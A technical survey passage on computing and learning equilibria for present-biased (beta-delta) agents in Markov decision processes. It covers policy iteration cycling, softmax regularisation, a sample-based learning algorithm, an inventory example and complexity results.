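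## 2022 to 2026: computing and learning an equilibrium

The two-state process has a choice in only one state, so a single equation gives its equilibrium. Larger processes are harder, even though Jaśkiewicz and Nowak's theorem lets a search consider only policies that use at most two actions in each state. With 20 states and four actions in each, there are still ten possibilities per state (four single actions and six pairs) and 10²⁰ in all. Two standard methods find an optimal policy for an exponential discounter without such a search, but both can fail when β is below 1.

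### Why the standard methods fail

Value iteration solves the Bellman equation by repeatedly updating a guess of the value function. When β is below 1, an update can move two nearby guesses further apart, because each self chooses its action using βδ but the update computes that action's value using δ.

In the two-state process with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, one round of updating can move two close guesses further apart. If the first guess makes state 2 worth 9.99 more than state 1, the self plays *b*, and the gap between the states becomes 11.00. If the second guess makes state 2 worth 10.01 more, the self plays *a*, and the gap becomes 8.99. The guesses started 0.02 apart and are now about 2 apart. Eshwar and colleagues note that nobody knows of a contraction (a step that always brings guesses closer together) whose fixed point is an equilibrium's payoffs.

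Policy iteration starts with a policy, computes its values exactly, switches to the best reply in every state, and repeats. With β = 1, no round lowers the value of any state. Since there are finitely many deterministic policies, the process eventually stops at an optimal one.

Present bias removes this guarantee. Suppose switching actions raises today's reward by x and lowers the expected continuation value by y. The current self gains if x is more than βδy, but earlier selves lose if x is less than δy. When every self in the two-state process plays *a*, switching to *b* gives x = 2 and y = 4.72, so βδy = 1.89 and δy = 3.78. Policy iteration therefore makes the switch, which lowers the values of both states, and the next round reverses it.

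There is also no fixed target, as Huang, Yu and Zhang (2026) point out in *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency*. For an exponential discounter, V⋆ exists before any computation begins, so one can prove convergence by measuring how far each round is from it. An equilibrium's value depends on a policy that is not yet known, and there may be several equilibria.

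Even someone who knew an equilibrium's payoffs would not immediately know the policy. In the two-state process, the current-self payoffs are 18 for both actions in state 1 and 31 in state 2, which seems to allow any mixture in state 1. But β times a state's continuation value equals the self's payoff there minus (1 − β) times its immediate reward. If later selves play *b* with probability p, the payoff from *b* is therefore

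2 + 0.4 [18 − 0.5 × 2p] + 0.4 [31 − 0.5 × 17] = 18.2 − 0.4p,

which equals 18 only if p is one half. These equations are linear in the probabilities, so in any finite process a linear program can recover the policy from the payoffs. The hard part is finding the payoffs.

For an exponential discounter, a single table of payoffs, with an entry for each state and action, identifies all the optimal policies, which are those that use only the highest-scoring actions in each state. Skalse and Abate proved that no such table exists in general for sophisticated agents with hyperbolic discounting. The toy process in which W offers 6 shows the same problem for β-δ weights. One equilibrium includes moving to W and another includes taking the 6, so the table would have to allow both actions. But a policy that does both is not an equilibrium, because it gives the self in B only 2.4, less than the 4.5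 it could have taken.

Skalse and Abate's remedy is a "canonical" policy, which chooses with equal probability among tied actions. They prove that every process that is sure to end has exactly one such policy. In the toy process, the self in W then chooses each of its two actions with probability one half. Moving to W is therefore worth 3.6 to the self in B, which takes the 4.5 instead.

### A bonus for randomness

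Ties cause much of the trouble, and Bayraktar and colleagues removed them by changing the problem slightly. In each period, the agent receives a bonus of λ times the entropy of its choice, which measures how random the choice is. For a finite list of actions, the entropy is −Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s), which is zero if the agent is certain to take one action and largest if all actions are equally likely.

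With the bonus, each self has a single best reply, the softmax rule:

π(a|s) = exp(Q^π(s,a)/λ) / Σ_c exp(Q^π(s,c)/λ),

where the sum runs over all available actions c and the payoffs include later selves' bonuses. If two actions are worth 18.1 and 18.0 and λ = 0.1, the self takes the better one with probability 0.73. With λ = 0.01, it takes it almost always.

Alj and Haurie's proof needed Kakutani's theorem because a self could have many best replies. When each self has a single best reply that varies continuously with the policy, L. E. J. Brouwer's older and simpler theorem is enough. By that theorem, a continuous map from a closed, bounded and convex set to itself has a fixed point, which here is an equilibrium of the problem with the bonus.

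Bayraktar and colleagues then let λ go to zero. A subsequence of the resulting equilibria converges to some policy. The softmax rule divides differences in payoff by λ, so along this subsequence the probability of any action clearly worse than the best one goes to zero. The limit policy therefore uses only best actions and is an equilibrium of the original problem. The theorem holds for any non-increasing discount function whose weights have a finite sum, not only for β-δ weights.

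The proof assumes finitely many states and a continuous set of actions, such as an interval. It also assumes that rewards and transition probabilities change at a bounded rate as the action varies. On an interval, entropy can fall without limit as the distribution over actions becomes more concentrated, so much of the proof goes into bounding it. This difficulty doesn't arise with finitely many actions.

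In the two-state process, the equilibrium probability of *b* is 0.520 with λ = 1, 0.513 with λ = 0.1 and 0.503 with λ = 0.01. As λ falls, the probability approaches one half, its value in the original equilibrium.

Bayraktar and colleagues use the softmax rule because it is an explicit formula. The original best replies form sets, which makes it awkward to compute a fixed point from them directly. They also criticise earlier algorithms for learning under non-exponential discounting because those algorithms look for the policy that is best for the first self, which later selves would abandon.

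### When repeated replies settle down

The softmax rule suggests a new version of policy iteration, in which each round computes the values of the current policy, including the bonus, and replaces the policy with the softmax reply to it. In the two-state process, each round multiplies a small error by about −0.0625/λ. The sign is negative because a self does best to be patient when its successors are impatient, and vice versa.

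With λ = 0.1, the error shrinks to about five eighths of its size in each round. Starting from "always *a*", the probability of *b* goes from 0 to 0.75, 0.35 and 0.61 before settling at 0.513. In the original process, no self could gain more than 0.002 by departing from this policy. With λ = 0.05, the error grows by a quarter in each round, and the probability ends up alternating between about 0.14 and 0.85. The bonus has to be large enough to prevent the cycle and small enough not to distort the answer much, and here a wide range of λ meets both conditions.

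A known last date also stops the cycle. Suppose the process ends at date T and the policy may differ from date to date. After one round of best replies, the last self makes its equilibrium choice, whatever the starting policy. After two rounds, so does the self before it, and after T + 1 rounds every self does, if there are no ties.

In continuous time there are infinitely many selves before any deadline, so this counting argument doesn't work. Huang and colleagues proved that softmax policy iteration still converges exponentially fast for a broad class of continuous-time processes with a deadline. They could not show that the values improve with each round. Instead, they showed that the changes between rounds shrink fast enough for the values to converge, and that the limit is an equilibrium. It also follows that their equations have exactly one solution.

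Earlier work on time-inconsistent problems mostly guessed the form of the solution case by case, but this method can start from any sufficiently smooth function. Huang and colleagues used it to compute a worker's effort under an incentive contract and a retiree's withdrawals from savings over an uncertain lifetime. The agent in their model can control the average direction of the process but not its volatility. The infinite-horizon case requires further conditions on discounting.

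Why an infinite horizon needs such conditions is clear from a paper that Cao and Wang posted in August 2026. Their discount weights are mixtures of exponential ones, Σᵢ wᵢρᵢᵏ for a reward k periods ahead, where the shares wᵢ add up to 1. The β-δ weights are the limiting case with two rates, δ and 0:

βδᵏ + (1 − β)0ᵏ, with 0⁰ = 1.

This is the earlier description of a present-biased self as a weighted average of an exponential discounter and an agent that counts only today's reward.

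Cao and Wang proved that softmax policy iteration converges if discounting is strong enough. If ρ is the largest rate in the mixture, each round multiplies the error by at most

θ = (ρC₁/λ)/(1 − ρC₀),

where C₀ and C₁ are constants that don't depend on ρ. The theorem requires ρC₀ and θ to be below 1. Since λ is in the denominator, a smaller bonus requires a smaller ρ. For β-δ weights, ρ is δ, so the condition limits the agent's long-run patience and ignores its present bias. It is far from necessary, because with β = 1 policy iteration works for any δ below 1.

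They also bounded how far the result is from an equilibrium of the original problem. With finitely many states, no self can gain more than a constant times

λ(1 + |ln λ|) + θⁿ⁻¹ × (initial error)

by departing from the policy after n rounds. More rounds reduce only the second term. A smaller bonus reduces the first but raises θ, and once θ reaches 1 the theorem no longer applies.

Their counterexample has discount weights ½(0.99)ᵏ + ½(0.01)ᵏ, which begin 1, 0.5, 0.490. These are almost the β-δ weights for β = 0.5 and δ = 0.99, which begin 1, 0.495, 0.490. The agent is in a state that costs 2 per period. It can pay an extra 4 to move permanently to a state that costs nothing, or choose any probability of leaving and pay in proportion. The weight on the entropy bonus is 0.01.

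If later selves will leave the bad state at once, the current self loses only about 3 from being there next period, less than the 4 it would lose by leaving now, so it stays. If later selves will almost always stay, the loss is about 50, so it leaves. Repeated best replies therefore alternate between two values for the bad state next period, about −3.04 and −50.7. Starting from a guess of zero, the iteration goes to −81.7, then −3.04, and then alternates between the two values forever.

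Yet there is exactly one equilibrium with the bonus. Its value is about −4.0, staying and leaving are almost equally good there, and the average probability of leaving is just under one half. Near this equilibrium, each round multiplies the error by more than 10, so the iteration moves away even if it starts very close.

Even without the bonus, when β = 0.5 and δ = 0.99, each self leaves with probability 0.48 in equilibrium, and best replies alternate forever between leaving at once and always staying.

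### Learning from samples

All these methods assume known transition probabilities. In reinforcement learning, an agent has to find a good policy from observed rewards and transitions. In 2024, Eshwar and colleagues published what they describe as the first reinforcement learning algorithm for finding a Markov perfect equilibrium under β-δ weights.

The algorithm keeps two numbers for each state and action. W(s,a) estimates the current-self payoff Q^π(s,a), and θ(s,a) is a preference that determines the policy through a softmax rule, so that π(a|s) is proportional to exp(θ(s,a)). Each round does the following for every state s and action a:

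1. Observe a next state s' after taking a in s.
2. Draw an action a' from the current policy in s'.
3. Update the payoff estimate: W(s,a) ← W(s,a) + ηₙ [ r(s,a) − (1 − β)δ r(s',a') + δW(s',a') − W(s,a) ].
4. Update the preference: θ(s,a) ← θ(s,a) + ξₙ [ W(s,a) − Σ_c π(c|s) W(s,c) ].

The step sizes ηₙ and ξₙ decrease over time. The first three terms in the third step are a sample of the first section's recursion, U₀ = r₀ + δU₁ − (1 − β)δr₁. In the two-state process at equilibrium, for example, the sample for *b* is 20 if the process moves to state 2. If it stays in state 1, the sample is 16.4 if the next action is *a* and 15.6 if it is *b*. These three outcomes have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the average sample is 18 and the estimate does not change, apart from noise.

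The fourth step makes an action more likely if its value is higher than the policy's average in that state. The ratio ηₙ/ξₙ goes to zero, so the estimates eventually change much more slowly than the policy, which in effect becomes a best reply to the current estimates before they change much. Policy iteration instead computes the full value of each new policy before replying to it, which is why it can jump back and forth between policies.

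Eshwar and colleagues proved three things:

- The estimates W stay bounded.
- If W were held fixed, the policy would come to use only the highest-scoring actions.
- If the estimates and the policy both converge, the limit is an equilibrium and its payoffs.

The paper does not prove that the algorithm converges, and it leaves better convergence guarantees to future work. It also has no result on how fast the algorithm learns or which equilibrium it finds. Each round needs a sample for every state and action, which is easy to get from a simulator but not for an agent that must learn by acting in the process itself.

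In the long run, the estimates for the two-state process follow a differential equation that moves them towards the payoffs of whichever policy is currently the best reply.

| β | If *a* currently looks better | If *b* currently looks better | End point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | pulls the estimates until *b* looks better | pulls them towards the payoffs of "always *b*" | "always *b*" |
| 0.5 | pulls the estimates until *b* looks better | pulls them until *a* looks better | 18 for both actions, mixing half and half |
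| 0.7 | pulls them towards the payoffs of "always *a*" | pulls the estimates until *a* looks better | "always *a*" |

At β = 0.5, the updates push the estimates from both sides toward the border where the actions look equally good, and the estimates then move along it to 18. The slower method reaches the equilibrium because of the same opposing pushes that make policy iteration cycle.

When there are several equilibria, the result depends on the starting point. In the goose example, the same kind of equation leads to the keeping equilibrium if the estimated value of keeping starts above 10, the value of selling, and to the selling equilibrium if it starts below 10. The mixed equilibrium is also a resting point of the equation, but any small disturbance pushes the estimate away from it.

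There appears to be no later algorithm that provably converges to a β-δ equilibrium when learning from samples. Eshwar's 2025 paper is instead about agents that can commit to a plan, and the 2026 convergence proofs assume a known model.

### The shop's equilibria

Eshwar and colleagues tested the algorithm on the previous section's inventory problem (β = 0.3, δ = 0.9 and room for two items). Each item costs 500, sells for 900 and costs 50 per day to store if unsold. Daily demand is zero, one or two items, with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Each morning, the owner sees the stock and decides how many items to order for that day.

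If the shop is empty, ordering two items instead of one lowers today's expected profit from 115 to 40. It also leaves an average of half an item more for tomorrow, which saves 250 if the next self always refills the shop to two. The saving is worth 225 when discounted by δ alone, so an exponential discounter orders two. Multiplying by β as well reduces it to 67.5, less than the 75 lost today, so the present-biased owner orders one. But if later selves stock only one item, a second leftover item is worth more than its price, and the current self orders two. As in the two-state process, each choice is the best reply to the other.

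Different runs of the algorithm ended at the three equilibria from the previous section. Eshwar and colleagues also tried the more usual approach, which adjusts the policy in the direction that most increases the current self's payoff, averaged over starting states. The table also includes a naive owner's policy.

| Policy | Order when empty | Order with one item left | Payoff when empty |
|---|---|---|---|
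| Usual approach | two | one | 1,228 |
| Equilibrium 3 | one (30%) or two (70%) | none | 1,064 |
| Equilibrium 1 | one (53%) or two (47%) | none (53%) or one (47%) | 1,053 |
| Equilibrium 2 | one (80%) or two (20%) | one | 1,040 |
| Naive owner | one | none | 831 |

The usual approach reaches the highest payoff in the table, but its policy is not an equilibrium, because a self with an empty shop could get 1,235.5 by ordering one item and leaving its successors to refill the shop. If every self does this, the result is the naive owner's policy. Changing θ changes what all selves do. The usual approach measures the effect of that change on the whole stream of rewards, while the algorithm's fourth step counts only what the current self gains by acting alone. With β = 1, both lead to the optimal policy.

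The three equilibria lie on a line segment. Let p₀ be the probability of ordering two items when the shop is empty, and p₁ the probability of ordering one when one is left. An extra item is equally attractive in both situations, so the owner has to be indifferent in both or in neither. This gives one condition, p₁ + 2p₀ = 1.41, and every pair that satisfies it is an equilibrium, with p₀ between 0.21 and 0.71. The payoff with an empty shop rises with p₀ from 1,040 to 1,064. The algorithm found the two ends of the segment and a point in between. Another run might well have found a fourth equilibrium, so a few runs can't show how many there are.

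### Selves that differ by age

In the β-δ model, every self has the same preferences relative to its own date. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) lets the discount function change with the agent's age, since children plan a few months ahead and adults plan for retirement. The agent's plans are consistent if and only if, at every age, its weights on the remaining dates are proportional to the weights it gave them at the start. If discounting depends only on how far away a date is, only exponential discounting meets this condition, as Strotz found. Many other discount functions meet it if they can change with age, such as one that weights every date up to a fixed one equally.

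They proved that a subgame-perfect equilibrium exists for time-inconsistent agents if there are finitely many actions and observations and rewards in the distant future matter little enough. The proof cuts the problem off at a finite date, works backwards, and takes the limit as that date goes to infinity. The equilibrium policy is deterministic but may depend on the whole history. The theorem doesn't require the environment to be a Markov process.

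The equilibrium need not be unique. In one example, an agent can stop once, collecting 1/2 at the first date, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. It cares only about the present and the next date. A naive agent always plans to stop at the next date, so it never collects anything. There are two equilibria, one in which selves are willing to stop on odd dates and one in which they do so on even dates. The first self prefers the even-date equilibrium, which gives it 2/3 instead of 1/2, and Lattimore and Hutter suggest that it can select that equilibrium because it moves first. They were surprised by how little work there was on choosing between equilibria.

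They also bounded the harm from slight inconsistency. A naive agent's loss, as valued by the first self, is at most the sum of the changes in the discount weights from one date to the next. For β-δ weights and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound after rescaling the weights is (1 − β)δ/(1 − δ). With β = 0.99 and δ = 0.8, the agent loses at most 0.04. With β = 0.5 and the same δ, the bound is 2. In the two-state process, whose largest reward is 17, this bound becomes 34, but the naive agent loses only 2.29.

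### How hard is the computation?

Lattimore and Hutter's proof doesn't provide an algorithm. Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, gave one for a special case. Each self in their model discounts exponentially, but the discount factor depends on the calendar date. If the factors approach a limit, then for all but finitely many values of that limit, all selves from some date on agree on a policy. The algorithm finds the earlier selves' choices by working backwards from that date.

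Gan and colleagues also proved that it is EXPTIME-hard to decide whether some subgame-perfect equilibrium starts with a given action, so no algorithm can do this in time polynomial in the length of the problem's description. This holds even if the discount factor changes only once, dropping to zero after a date T.

The problem is hard because T is written in binary. One million takes only 20 binary digits, but working backwards from that date takes a million steps, and in general there is no shortcut. The hardness would disappear if the length of the description grew in proportion to T. The proof starts from the problem of an exponential discounter with a deadline at T, which is already known to be this hard. It then adds to every state an action with a large reward now and a large penalty afterwards. Selves with a positive discount factor avoid this action, while a self with a factor of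 zero always takes it, so the date at which the factor drops to zero acts as the deadline.

The selves in Gan and colleagues' model disagree because they live at different dates, and each one discounts all future periods at a constant rate, so the result is not about present bias. β-δ selves all have the same preferences relative to their own date, and a stationary equilibrium has no switching date that a few digits could encode.

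Nobody seems to have published either a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a stationary β-δ equilibrium or a proof that finding one is hard. The closest results concern games between several players. *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021) proves that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems, including the search for Nash equilibria, that always have a solution, though finding it may mean following a path through an enormous network. Most computer scientists believe that the hardest problems in PPAD have no efficient algorithm.

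Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022), in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, showed that the problem remains PPAD-hard when only one player acts in each state. They also reduced such games to ones in which each player controls a single state. These resemble a decision process with one self per state. They found polynomial-time algorithms for some reward structures. Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, simplified the hardness proof and constructed three-player games in which every stationary equilibrium involves irrational numbers, so none can be written exactly as fractions.

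These results don't settle the β-δ case. That problem might be easier, because β-δ selves have the same rewards and differ only in which date they call the present, while the players in these games can have entirely different rewards. A β-δ self also puts the extra discount on later visits to the same state, which a player who controls a state in these games does not. The softmax rule turns the search for an approximate equilibrium into a search for a fixed point of a continuous function, so the β-δ problem probably belongs to PPAD, but whether it is among the hardest problems in that class is open.

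*Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Albers and Kraft, 2016) studies a naive present-biased agent that works through a network of tasks towards a reward, putting an extra discount β on everything after the next step. Predicting what the agent will do is computationally easy, but for any β strictly between 0 and 1, it is NP-complete to decide whether someone could get the agent to the end for a given reward by removing some of its options.

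In their example, Alice can earn 1 euro by washing the family car. The work costs her i/50 on day i, because the car keeps getting dirtier, and β is one third. Every day she prefers to wash it tomorrow, until she gives up on day 50. If her family sets a deadline of day 16, she washes the car that day, because the work costs her 0.32, slightly less than the third of a euro at which she values the reward.
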